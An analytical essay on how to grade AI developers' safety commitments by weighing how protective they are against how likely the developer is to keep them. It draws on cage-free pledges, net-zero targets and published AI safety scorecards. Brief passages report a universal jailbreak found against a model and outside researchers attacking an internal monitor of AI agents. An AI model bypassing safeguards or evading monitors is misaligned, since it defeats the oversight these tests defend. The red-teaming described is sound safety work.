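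If the developer keeps ten easy promises in a row, the odds that it is reliable rise only to (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1, because a reliable developer is only slightly more likely to keep each one. The chance that it keeps a hard promise rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Keeping a single hard promise instead would be better evidence, raising the odds to 4 to 1 and the chance to 0.68. The simple formula, with its prior of five in ten, would have given 0.75 after the ten easy promises, which is far too high if these assumptions are roughly right.

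A grader who doesn't want to build such a model can give less weight to promises that are easy to keep. Suppose the three commitments that the developer kept were all promises to produce reports, and the one it broke was hard to keep. If each report counts as a quarter of a case, the estimate for another hard promise is (5 + 0.75) / (10 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.49, down from 0.57. The weight of a quarter is a judgment call, so the grader should publish it.

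Most of the demanding promises in safety frameworks are conditional, which is the main difficulty in estimating whether companies will keep them. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires any model that reaches High capability to have safeguards before deployment. The grader should leave such a commitment out of the record until a model reaches the threshold.

The few conditional commitments that have come due are useful evidence, but the results are mixed. The release of Claude Opus 4 triggered two of Anthropic's commitments at once. The company put its ASL-3 safeguards in place but only partly delivered the definition of ASL-4. The commitment it kept in full protected people more directly and was probably also more expensive, so cost isn't the only thing that determines which commitments a company keeps.

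When a company's record is not enough to go on, the grader has to reason from its situation, including the cost and feasibility of the promise, any legal duty to keep it, and whether anyone inside could stop a release. The evidence on the last point is discouraging. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. These findings justify lowering an estimate somewhat, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.4, but they can't support a precise figure because nobody has measured how much a risk officer improves the odds.

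### What outsiders can verify

Sometimes a commitment has come due and outsiders still can't tell whether the company kept it. OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not kept this pledge, and Altman later reaffirmed it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how it divides its computing power, so a grader could calculate the estimate both ways. Adding this pledge to a record of three kept out of four gives 0.53 if OpenAI broke it and 0.60 if OpenAI kept it.

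Independent testers can also run out of access or time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent six hours attacking the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses them for many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version. A promise to have sufficient safeguards before release depends on that version, so the evidence that OpenAI kept such a promise would come mainly from OpenAI.

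After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than that of human researchers.

Deeper access turns up things the public record wouldn't show. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally and found several new vulnerabilities. A grader with only OpenAI's description would probably have rated the system too highly.

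Outside reviews can also help score a promise to publish something separately from a promise to do it well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its claim about the risks of AI automating AI research. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. Anthropic kept its promise to publish, but it would have earned less credit for a promise to publish a sound argument.

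The absence of reported breaches is stronger evidence that a company kept a commitment when outsiders were more likely to notice a breach. Suppose a commitment had a 0.57 chance of being kept and nobody has reported a breach. If outsiders would have caught a breach 90% of the time, the chance that the company kept the commitment rises to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.43 × 0.1) = 0.93. If they would have caught it only 40% of the time, the chance rises to 0.69. Many internal safety commitments are probably closer to the 40% case, so the absence of reported breaches should raise the estimate only modestly.

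The terms of the new evaluator programs will affect this detection rate. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a grader could treat repeated refusals as mild evidence against the company. But according to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which is the information most needed for a scorecard. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so it should be easier to find out whether Anthropic keeps its commitments. Anthropic could look worse at first, simply because outsiders will catch more of its failures.

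### Surveys, panels and markets

When the record is sparse, a grader can ask other people for estimates, most simply by surveying experts who each give a probability and a reason. The grader must be able to settle the question later. "Will OpenAI honour its evaluator pledge?" is too vague. A better question would be "By 31 March 2027, will at least one outside organisation confirm that its staff can use OpenAI's internal messaging system and talk to employees without prior approval?"

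Suppose five experts answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8. The median is 0.35 and the mean is 0.43. The median is less sensitive to one extreme answer, but the grader should publish all five, because a spread from 0.2 to 0.8 means the experts disagree about something important. The expert who answered 0.8 may know about a negotiation, or may have read the question differently.

A Delphi panel is a way to estimate the probability that a commitment will be kept. The experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's estimates and reasons, and then answer again, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method works well for sharing information that only some members have, but it can produce agreement that nobody has good grounds for. A panel mostly of people who want to work with the developer would have this problem from the start.

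In a forecasting market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 35 cents suggests a probability of about 0.35. Traders have a reason to look for information and to correct prices that seem wrong. But markets on narrow questions about corporate policy may attract few traders, in which case one person with a strong opinion can set the price. Disputes over what counts as "kept" also affect the price, because traders are betting partly on how the judge will read the rules.

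For a conditional commitment, the market can cancel all trades and return the money if the trigger never occurs. The price then estimates the chance that the company keeps its commitment once the trigger has occurred, which is the number the grader needs. But traders may have to tie up their money for years on a trigger that never occurs.

These methods pool existing evidence, so if the experts and traders all rely on the same few public cases, their agreement adds little to the grader's own estimate. The methods are most useful when some participants know how the company makes decisions.

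### Checking the forecasts

Once commitments come due, the grader can measure how good the forecasts were with the Brier score, the standard measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for kept, 0 for broken), so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a grader gave three commitments probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the developer kept only the first. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.49 / 3 = 0.163. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. But three forecasts are too few to show much about the grader's accuracy. If the developer had also kept the second commitment, the score would have been 0.097.

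The Brier score rewards a grader for distinguishing the commitments that companies will keep from those they won't, and for being calibrated. If a grader is calibrated, companies keep about 80% of the commitments that the grader gave a probability of 0.8, for example. Even a perfectly calibrated grader may not have a very low score. If a grader gives ten commitments a probability of 0.8 each and companies keep eight of them, the Brier score is 0.16.

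Checking calibration requires many cases. If ten commitments each have a 0.8 probability of being kept, anywhere from six to ten could easily be kept. With a hundred, the share kept would normally fall between 72% and 88%. No single developer has that many commitments coming due, so a scorecard would have to pool its forecasts across companies and years. It should pool promises to publish separately from promises that require a sacrifice. Otherwise a grader could earn an excellent score by predicting that companies will publish their reports, and readers would not know whether to trust the same grader's forecast that a company will stop training a dangerous model.

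## Multiplying protection by probability

Multiplying a commitment's stringency, S, by its probability of fulfilment, p, gives the discounted score p × S. Developer A gets 0.3 × 90 = 27 and Developer B gets 0.8 × 45 = 36, so B comes first.

The product is an expected value, the average protection people would get if the same situation came up many times. In 100 cases like A's, the developer would keep its promise about 30 times and provide 90 points of protection each time. That makes 2,700 points, or 27 per case. The calculation counts the other 70 cases as zero, which is usually too low.

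### Adding the fallback

A developer that breaks a promise normally still does something to limit the danger. If F is the protection from that fallback, the score becomes

p × S + (1 − p) × F.

Suppose A would still run filters and monitoring worth 30 points if it released a model without outside approval, while B's fallback is worth only 10. A now scores 27 + 0.7 × 30 = 48, and B scores 36 + 0.2 × 10 = 38. The order reverses, although the promises and the chances of keeping them haven't changed. A will probably need its fallback, so each extra point of fallback adds 0.7 to A's score, compared with 0.2 for B.

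F should describe what the developer would do if it had just broken its promise. A grader can start from the safeguards the developer already runs on its current models, but that estimate is probably too high, because a company under enough pressure to release a model early may also have cut back its monitoring.

The formula can also be written as F + p × (S − F), which separates the protection people would get anyway from what the promise adds. A's promise adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 points and B's adds 0.8 × 35 = 28, assuming each company would have provided its fallback without the promise. People are therefore safer with A, even though B's promise adds more protection. A scorecard should use the total if it rates companies and the added points if it rates commitments.

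### Reliance and partial delivery

A broken promise can also leave people worse off than no promise at all. A government might decide not to require outside testing because the developers have already promised it. If R is the protection that people lose by relying on a promise the developer then breaks, the score is

p × S + (1 − p) × (F − R).

When R = 20 for both developers, A and B tie at 34. If R is higher for both, B scores higher because A is more likely to break its promise. Scores can also be negative. A promise with a stringency of 90, no fallback and a reliance cost of 20 does more harm than good on average when p is below about 0.18.

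R is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because the grader has to guess what other people would have done. R also depends on whether anyone believed the promise, and publishing a low probability gives readers a reason to doubt it. It makes sense to leave R out unless the grader can name who relied on the promise and what they gave up.

To account for partial delivery, the calculation only needs more than two outcomes. Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of waiting for outside approval, a 0.4 chance of letting the outside body examine the model but releasing it before the verdict, and a 0.3 chance of skipping the examination. If these outcomes are worth 90, 50 and 30 points, A scores 27 + 20 + 9 = 56.

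The grader has to judge separately how much protection each outcome gives. OpenAI's half credit for its embedded-evaluator pledge measures how much of the promise it kept, but the short assessments it agreed to could give more or less than half the protection that employee-level access would.

### What happened with cage-free pledges

Animal welfare researchers have already used this kind of discount. Many food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, most often by 2025, and charities wanted to know what the promises were worth before they came due. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, which Saulius Šimčikas wrote in 2019, estimates how many chickens the pledges cover and multiplies by the share he expected to benefit. These are the main steps for eggs, with his 90% confidence intervals:

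| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hens used by companies with pledges | 210–270 million in the US, 100–300 million elsewhere |
| Hens that would have been cage-free anyway | 79–180 million |
| Hens that the pledges should take out of cages | 240–390 million |
| Share of those hens for which companies will deliver | 48–84% |
| Years that the change lasts | 4–36, with a mean of 15 |
| Spending on the cage-free campaigns | $36–84 million |

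With rough middle values, 300 million hens × 0.65 × 15 years ÷ $60 million gives about 49 years of hen life per dollar. The published range of 9 to 120 also covers broilers, chickens raised for meat. Šimčikas was much less confident about the broiler pledges and estimated the share that would be kept at 1% to 94%, with a mean of 24%. Higher-welfare broilers would probably cost more, and campaigners had told him that without further pressure only the most socially responsible companies would follow through.

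Earlier estimates used similar discounts. Rethink Priorities lists one that gave cage-free pledges a 60% chance of being kept and broiler pledges 30%. It also lists one from Animal Charity Evaluators that used a range of 30% to 86% for welfare pledges in general.

Šimčikas estimated the share of chickens that would benefit, rather than the chance that each company would keep its whole promise, because he expected some companies to deliver only in some countries. Some later did. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release on LiveNews.co.nz, compares companies' own figures by region. At the hotel group IHG, 99.2% of US hotels met the pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Unilever says it has gone fully cage-free in Europe and North America, but only 7% of its eggs in Asia and Oceania were cage-free in 2023, the latest year with a figure. A yes-or-no score would count both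 global pledges as broken and give no credit for the hens that benefited.

Using a share works for hens because taking half of them out of cages gives roughly half the benefit. It would work badly for a promise to secure a model's weights, because if a company secures only half of the servers that hold them, a thief can still steal them from the other half.

The forecast for eggs has held up reasonably well. By February 2026, companies had kept 64% of the cage-free pledges due in 2025 or earlier, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, which is within the predicted range of 48% to 84%. The forecast for broilers was too optimistic. Companies had kept only 6% of the broiler pledges due by then, far below the mean forecast of 24%. The mean is a more useful test here than the predicted range of 1% to 94%, which almost any result would have fallen within.

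These comparisons are loose. Šimčikas predicted a share of chickens, while the later figures count pledges, including some that companies made after his estimate. He also assumed that campaigners would spend little on making companies comply, and acknowledged that this would probably never happen. Faunalytics describes advocacy groups checking company reports, suppliers and audits. If those checks helped, the egg companies would have kept fewer pledges without them.

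The success rate for early deadlines can also be a poor guide to later ones. In July 2025 the rate for pledges due by 2024 was 92%, which would have been a badly wrong prediction for the next group. More than 1,000 pledges came due in 2025, and Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* gives 1,147 companies with earlier deadlines. If the two counts are comparable, an overall rate of 64% means that companies had kept only about a third of the 2025 pledges two months after the deadline. That share may rise, since some companies will deliver or report late. Still, a grader who multiplies by the success rate for early deadlines may be relying on the companies that found the change easiest.

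### What multiplication takes for granted

Multiplying a commitment's stringency score by the probability that it will be kept only makes sense if twice the score means twice the protection. SaferAI's scale, which has seven unevenly spaced scores, wasn't designed to be proportional to protection, so a commitment scored 50% may not protect people twice as well as one scored 25%.

The choice of scale can decide the ranking. Suppose the first 20 points on the stringency scale are only for paperwork that protects nobody. A's real stringency is then 70 and B's is 25. Multiplying these by the same probabilities as before gives 21 and 20, which puts A narrowly ahead, even though the stringency scores are still in the same order.

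A grader can avoid this by defining stringency as the share of expected harm that the commitment would prevent if kept. A score of 0 then means no protection, and a score of 80 means twice as much protection as a score of 40.

The probability must also refer to the same event as the stringency score. A grader might give 90 points to a promise that an outside body must approve each model. If there is a 0.3 chance that the company waits for approval, the product is 27. Using the 0.9 chance that the company will publish some kind of outside review would wrongly give 81.

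Counting pledges causes the same error when the benefit depends on the number of hens. Betts presented the 92% figure in a forum post, and a reader pointed out that it would overstate progress if companies that use more hens kept fewer of their pledges. Suppose nine companies use a million hens each and keep their pledges, while a tenth company uses 11 million and doesn't. The companies have kept 90% of the pledges, but only 45% of the hens benefit.

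Faunalytics reports an estimate that 75% of US hens needed to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges. The actual share was 46%, about 61% of what was required, and some of those hens supply companies that never made a pledge.

For a conditional commitment, a grader should multiply stringency by probability within each situation and then average the results. Averaging stringency and probability separately before multiplying can give the wrong score. Suppose a promise to pause is equally likely to come due in a mild situation, where a pause is worth 20 points and the developer has a 0.9 chance of pausing, or in a severe one, where a pause is worth 100 points and the chance is 0.3. The average stringency is 60 and the average probability is 0.6, which gives a score of 36. But the expected protection is only 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 30 = 24. Averaging first overstates the score because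 the developer is less likely to pause when a pause matters more. This seems a realistic worry for AI, since a very capable model is both more dangerous and more expensive to hold back.

If a grader defines stringency as a share of expected harm, multiplying by the probability of the trigger would count that probability twice. Expected harm already accounts for it, because a danger that will probably never arise contributes little expected harm.

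The formula also treats a sure 27 points as equal to a 0.3 chance of 90. That is defensible if the points stand for expected harm prevented, since a grader who wants to prevent as much harm as possible on average has no reason to prefer certainty. But a government that has to plan for the worst case may prefer modest protection it can count on.

One way to include that preference is to take the square root of each outcome's points, average the roots, and square the result, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Without fallbacks, A drops from 27 to about 8 and B from 36 to 29, so B's lead grows. With the fallbacks of 30 and 10, A scores about 45 and B 36, so A stays ahead. In this example, knowing what happens after a broken promise matters more to the ranking than deciding how cautious to be.

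The formula p × S also fails when a safeguard is worthless below a minimum level. Some safeguards are like this because an attacker only needs one way in. Suppose security for a model's weights provides no protection below a score of 60. The formula gives 50 to both a certain score of 50 and a 0.5 chance of 100, but the certain 50 is worth nothing. If A's and B's promises were about this kind of security, B's 45 points would be worth zero and A would rank higher with 27. The grader should convert each outcome into actual protection before multiplying by its probability.

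Two commitments that work only together need similar treatment. Suppose a company promises to test for a dangerous ability and to contain it, and each promise is worth 50 points and has a 0.6 chance of being kept. Adding the discounted scores gives 60. But if people are protected only when the company keeps both promises, and keeping one is independent of keeping the other, the right figure is 0.36 × 100 = 36. It could be as high as 60 if the company would keep either both promises or neither.

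### Which promises the score rewards

Companies can choose what to promise, so a scoring rule may change their promises. Suppose the chance that a company keeps a promise falls steadily as the promise gets stricter, so that p = 1 − S/100. The discounted score is then

S × (1 − S/100) = S − S²/100.

Its slope is 1 − S/50, which reaches zero at S = 50, so the score peaks there.

| Stringency | Probability of fulfilment | Product |
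|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 19 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If graders take promises at face value, a company can score 100 with a promise it never keeps. If they count only the share of promises kept, it can score well by promising almost nothing. Multiplying protection by probability rewards substantial promises that the company is likely to keep.

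This is a merit when the probability falls because stronger promises really are harder to keep. If nobody yet knows how to meet a promise worth 90, the company will provide more protection on average by promising 50 and putting its effort into that. The highest-scoring promise is also stronger for companies that can do more. For a better-equipped company with p = 1 − S/150, it is worth 75 and scores 37.5.

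Multiplying protection by probability can reward a company for weakening its promise. This is a fault when the probability is low because the company doesn't want to pay. Suppose a company could keep a promise worth 80 if it spent the money, but has only a 0.2 chance of doing so, which gives it a score of 16. It could raise the score to 80 by funding the work, or to 25 by switching to a weaker promise worth 50 that it has a 0.5 chance of keeping. Weakening the promise is much cheaper. A grader can make this less attractive by publishing the company's current score next to the score it would get if it funded the original promise.

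The formula doesn't quite reward timidity, though. A company that aimed purely for the highest score would keep only half its promises, since that is where either line peaks. Many people would find this unacceptable even if average protection were at its highest.

Adding the fallback (F) and the reliance cost (R) moves the peak to 50 + (F − R)/2 on the original line. With a fallback of 30 and no reliance cost, the best promise is one that would score 65 for protection if kept, because failure does less damage. With a reliance cost of 20 and no fallback, the best promise would score 40. A company can therefore promise more if it has a good fallback, but should promise less if its failure would hurt people who trusted it.

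Outsiders can often change the probability that a company keeps its promise, although the discussion so far has treated it as something they can only observe. Rethink Priorities quotes a transparency statement in which the charity Compassion in World Farming attributes half the overall cost of a welfare commitment to following up with the company afterwards. A low probability for a demanding promise may therefore be a reason to push the company harder. If graders only used it to mark the promise down, they could discourage commitments that companies would have kept under pressure.

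Under the formula, the same gain in reliability raises the score more when the promise is stricter. Without fallbacks, raising the probability by 0.1 adds 9 points to A's score and 4.5 to B's. A could raise the probability of keeping its promise by funding the work in advance, or by giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a release.

### Counting only credible targets

Climate researchers have discounted promises without multiplying by a probability. Many countries have promised to reach net zero, the point at which they add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove. Projected warming is much lower if every country keeps its promise than if current policies continue. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) gives projections between these two.

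They checked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether the country's current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They then rated their confidence in the target as higher, lower or much lower. The European Union passed all the tests and got the higher rating. About 90% of the targets got one of the other two. The researchers then projected warming with different groups of promises included:

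| What the projection counts | Median warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The same, plus lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| The same, plus much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

The biggest drop, from 2.4°C to 2.0°C, comes from the lower-confidence targets. A reader can see how much depends on the countries that set them without deciding whether their chance of success is 0.3 or 0.5. The ranges around the medians are wide, however. With current policies alone, warming in 2100 could be from 1.7°C to 3.0°C, depending on how governments continue those policies after 2030.

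An AI scorecard could do the same by showing the protection from well-supported commitments alone, then from those plus the doubtful ones, then from all commitments. This suits a grader who can sort commitments into groups but can't defend a precise probability. The three tests also carry over fairly well. A grader could ask whether a law requires the developer to keep the commitment, whether the developer has published a plan, and whether it has started the work.

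The drawback is that each projection counts a promise fully or not at all. If the cut-off for "well supported" is a probability of 0.5, A's promise contributes nothing at 0.49 and all 90 points at 0.51. With multiplication, the same change raises the score from 44 to 46. The groups also don't give a single best estimate, so a reader who needs one has to decide how much to trust each group.

Rogelj and colleagues also defend targets that don't yet look credible. They argue that targets naturally come before implementation, and that a target a country is certain to meet adds no ambition. The same could be true of safety commitments. A developer that promises something before it knows how to deliver will look unreliable at first. A fair grader would estimate the probability that it will keep the promise again once the developer has had time to start the work.

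### Objections to a single discounted number

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute don't multiply their grades by the probability that a commitment will be kept. The Future of Life Institute does consider whether companies keep their word. In July 2026 it told Anthropic to "restore credibility of commitments", but that advice included no estimate of how much credibility the company had lost.

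In the same assessment, the Future of Life Institute also praised the detail of Anthropic's framework, so readers can see a strength and a weakness that a single multiplied score would merge. Alaga and colleagues likewise propose a separate grade for each criterion.

One reason to avoid multiplying is that it makes the score look more precise than it is. A score of 27 combines the errors of two uncertain judgments. Suppose A's probability could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5 and its stringency from 80 to 95. Its discounted score then runs from 12 to 48. If B's probability is between 0.6 and 0.9 and its stringency between 35 and 55, its score runs from 21 to 50. The ranges overlap so much that calling B the winner would be misleading.

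The grader should publish those ranges and call the result a tie if necessary. Leaving out the probability doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a face-value score assumes that p = 1, which is almost certainly wrong for a demanding promise. A wide range can be enough for some decisions. The top of Rethink Priorities' range is 13 times the bottom, yet Šimčikas could still conclude that the campaigns were very cost-effective. He couldn't have used a range that wide to rank two similar campaigns.

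Rated companies will also dispute the probabilities. A developer can check a grader's description of its framework, but an estimate that it has a 30% chance of keeping its word sounds like an accusation. The developer may have private evidence that the estimate is wrong. It may also stop answering the grader's questions, which would hurt a scorecard that relies partly on company surveys, as the Future of Life Institute's does.

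Publishing the inputs makes these disputes easier to handle, because the company can challenge a particular number with evidence and readers can substitute their own. The grader can also publish the point at which the ranking changes. Without fallbacks, A overtakes B once A's probability passes 0.4, because 0.4 × 90 = 36. Whether A's probability is above 0.4 is easier to settle than whether it is exactly 0.3. Some companies will still object, and a grader who needs their cooperation may reasonably decide that the number isn't worth the risk of losing it.

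The most serious objection to multiplying is that two very different promises can get the same score. A promise rated 90 for protection with a 0.3 probability of being kept scores 27, and so does one rated 30 with a probability of 0.9. A regulator should respond to the first by making the company keep its promise, perhaps through a legal duty or outside checks. The second is already likely to be kept, so better enforcement would do little, and the regulator needs to ask for a stronger promise.

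Printing p and S beside the product solves most of this, though many readers will look only at the product. The product is most useful to someone who must choose one developer, such as a government agency buying an AI system, and who would otherwise weigh the two numbers by instinct. A regulator deciding what to change at each company doesn't need it.

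## Giving protection and credibility separate grades

A grader who scores protection and credibility separately doesn't have to decide how much of one to trade for the other. With credibility also scored from 0 to 100, Developer A gets 90 for protection and 30 for credibility, and Developer B gets 45 for protection and 80 for credibility. GovAI's rubric separates protection from credibility almost completely, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index separates them only partly.

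### The GovAI rubric

Alaga and colleagues sort seven criteria into three categories: effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Each criterion has between two and four indicators, which are more specific things for a grader to look for. There are 21 in all:

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways from the measures to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; expert opinion |
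| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; competence of the developer; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
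| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework; audits of its implementation |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grader considers how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. The standard is absolute, so a company can't earn an A just by matching its best competitors. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

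They recommend grading the seven criteria. Grading all 21 indicators would often take too long, and a single overall grade would lose too much detail. Their sample grades show what it would lose. These are two of the five invented frameworks that Alaga and colleagues use as examples, here called P and Q:

| Criterion | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | D | F |
| Robustness | E | E |
| Feasibility | F | D |
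| Compliance | E | E |
| Empowerment | C | C |
| Transparency | E | F |
| External scrutiny | E | E |

If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, framework P averages 1.5 for effectiveness and 1.3 for adherence, while framework Q averages 0.5 and 2.0. P would protect people more if its company followed it, but Q's company is more likely to follow its framework. Averaging all seven grades gives P 1.3 and Q 1.1, which makes the two frameworks look similar.

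### Which criteria measure protection

Effectiveness corresponds to stringency, and adherence corresponds to the probability of fulfilment. (The paper's table of sample grades calls the adherence category "implementation".)

In the GovAI rubric, "credibility" is an effectiveness criterion and doesn't measure whether a company will keep its commitments. A company could get an A for credibility by publishing a well-argued plan that it has no intention of carrying out. Using this grade to measure reliability would count protection twice and ignore whether the company will follow through.

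Assurance affects both protection and credibility. A low assurance grade should mostly widen the range around the other grades. But some assurance indicators also affect those grades directly, because clear wording makes a commitment more stringent and regular audits of implementation make it more likely to be kept.

The indicator for revisions also needs care. Alaga and colleagues want companies to keep reviewing their frameworks and update them as the science improves, which makes sense for a young field. But a company could satisfy this indicator with frequent updates that each remove some protection, so the grader has to check whether the changes add or remove protection.

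The adherence criteria have a bigger gap. They mostly cover a company's internal arrangements, such as who is responsible for each task and whether anyone checks that it is done. A record of similar work counts as evidence of competence, but no indicator measures how many earlier safety commitments the company has kept. The indicator for incentives covers the staff who carry out the framework. A company could reward them for following the rules and still drop the rules when a competitor released a better model.

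Adherence grades are therefore better for adjusting a base rate than for replacing it. A letter grade also can't be read as a probability, because nobody knows how often companies with a C for compliance keep their commitments.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The cheapest is a survey in which independent experts grade each criterion and can explain their reasons. The organiser publishes the average grade for each criterion and, ideally, how much the experts disagreed. More than 20 experts would be best, but few people have the necessary knowledge, and the survey takes a long time to fill in.

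In this version of a Delphi study, the experts also discuss the grades at a workshop before revising them. They may shift towards the view of the most prominent person there instead of the best argument, which is more likely at a workshop than in a written exchange.

In an audit, the company gives outside experts confidential documents and lets them interview staff and visit its offices. Alaga and colleagues consider audits especially useful for four criteria, including all three adherence criteria. Surveying experts about effectiveness and using audits for adherence would be sensible, although audits cost more and depend on the company's full cooperation.

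SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute don't use the GovAI rubric for their scorecards. SaferAI has its own criteria, which the institute borrows for its grades on frameworks. The institute's summer 2026 report also doesn't list the rubric among related projects. A company or a government could have applied it privately, since audits usually involve confidentiality agreements.

Public documents do contain some evidence for an adherence grade. The institute's grading sheets, which give reviewers the evidence on each company, describe who oversees safety decisions. This is what the Future of Life Institute had found by early June 2026:

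| Company | Oversight of safety decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The board and the trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on competitors posing more risk. |
| OpenAI | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse decisions. |
| Google DeepMind | No board committee for risk in the framework |
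| Meta | The board oversees compliance, with no stated power over deployment. |
| xAI | No oversight body in the framework |

OpenAI would probably do best on the rubric's indicator for oversight. But its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal team that reviews test results and safeguards, and the institute recommends removing that power. The override would lower OpenAI's grade for empowerment, which covers whether safety staff can act without interference. A grader should also find out whether the board committee has ever used its power to reverse decisions.

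### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The safety frameworks domain grades what companies have published. Two others, risk assessment and current harms, are meant to grade what companies have done. Risk assessment covers the tests a company ran on its flagship model, and current harms covers known incidents, military use and how models perform on safety benchmarks. The remaining domains are existential safety (plans for controlling extremely capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

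Seven outside experts graded the companies, each covering only the domains they knew well and using a written scale for each domain. A C for current harms means that moderate failures happen occasionally and that serious harms are mostly under control. The experts could decide how much each indicator mattered within a domain, so one could base most of a frameworks grade on thresholds while another based most of it on who has the authority to stop a release.

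The institute then averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. All domains count equally, so the frameworks domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. Even if Anthropic had got an F for its framework, its overall score would have dropped only to about 2.2, still above Google DeepMind's 2.01.

Averaging the experts' grades can also hide disagreement. Two experts might give a framework an A- for its detail, and two might give it a C- because they doubt the company will follow it. On the institute's scale those grades are worth 3.7 and 1.7, so the average is 2.7, a B-. The average would be the same if all four considered the framework slightly above average and gave it a B-. Readers can't tell these cases apart because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

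### Grades in 2025 and 2026

The winter 2025 edition used eight experts and 35 indicators, and didn't include Mistral. The table combines its results, from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 report, with those for summer 2026:

| Company | Frameworks, winter | Frameworks, summer | Risk assessment, summer | Current harms, summer | Overall, winter | Overall, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
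| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | F | C- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ | D | D- | F | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F | – | 0.33 |

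The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades for overall results. The summer report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, both for a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that equals a C+. Between the two editions' tables, OpenAI drops from C+ to C, although its score fell by only 0.03.

Meta and Alibaba Cloud show why separate grades are useful. Meta did better on its framework than on current harms, while Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms. These scores don't measure whether either company keeps its promises, because current harms includes many things that companies never promised, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't published a framework. A credibility grade would have to compare each company's behaviour with its own commitments.

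The grades for practice also rely partly on what companies choose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are true, so companies may get credit for safeguards that work less well than reported.

The frameworks grade also reflects some evidence about practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- on frameworks without having published one, partly because the experts gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams.

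### How the experts treated weakened pledges

According to the summer report, four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause dangerous work unilaterally. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even so, Anthropic's grade for frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

Anthropic's policy was still the most detailed, with outside reviews of its risk reports and an executive responsible for the policy. Anthropic had also published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which gives numbers for the harms it covers, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These improvements may have outweighed the weaker pause promise. If so, the single grade combined better documentation with lower confidence that Anthropic would keep its word, and readers saw only the net improvement.

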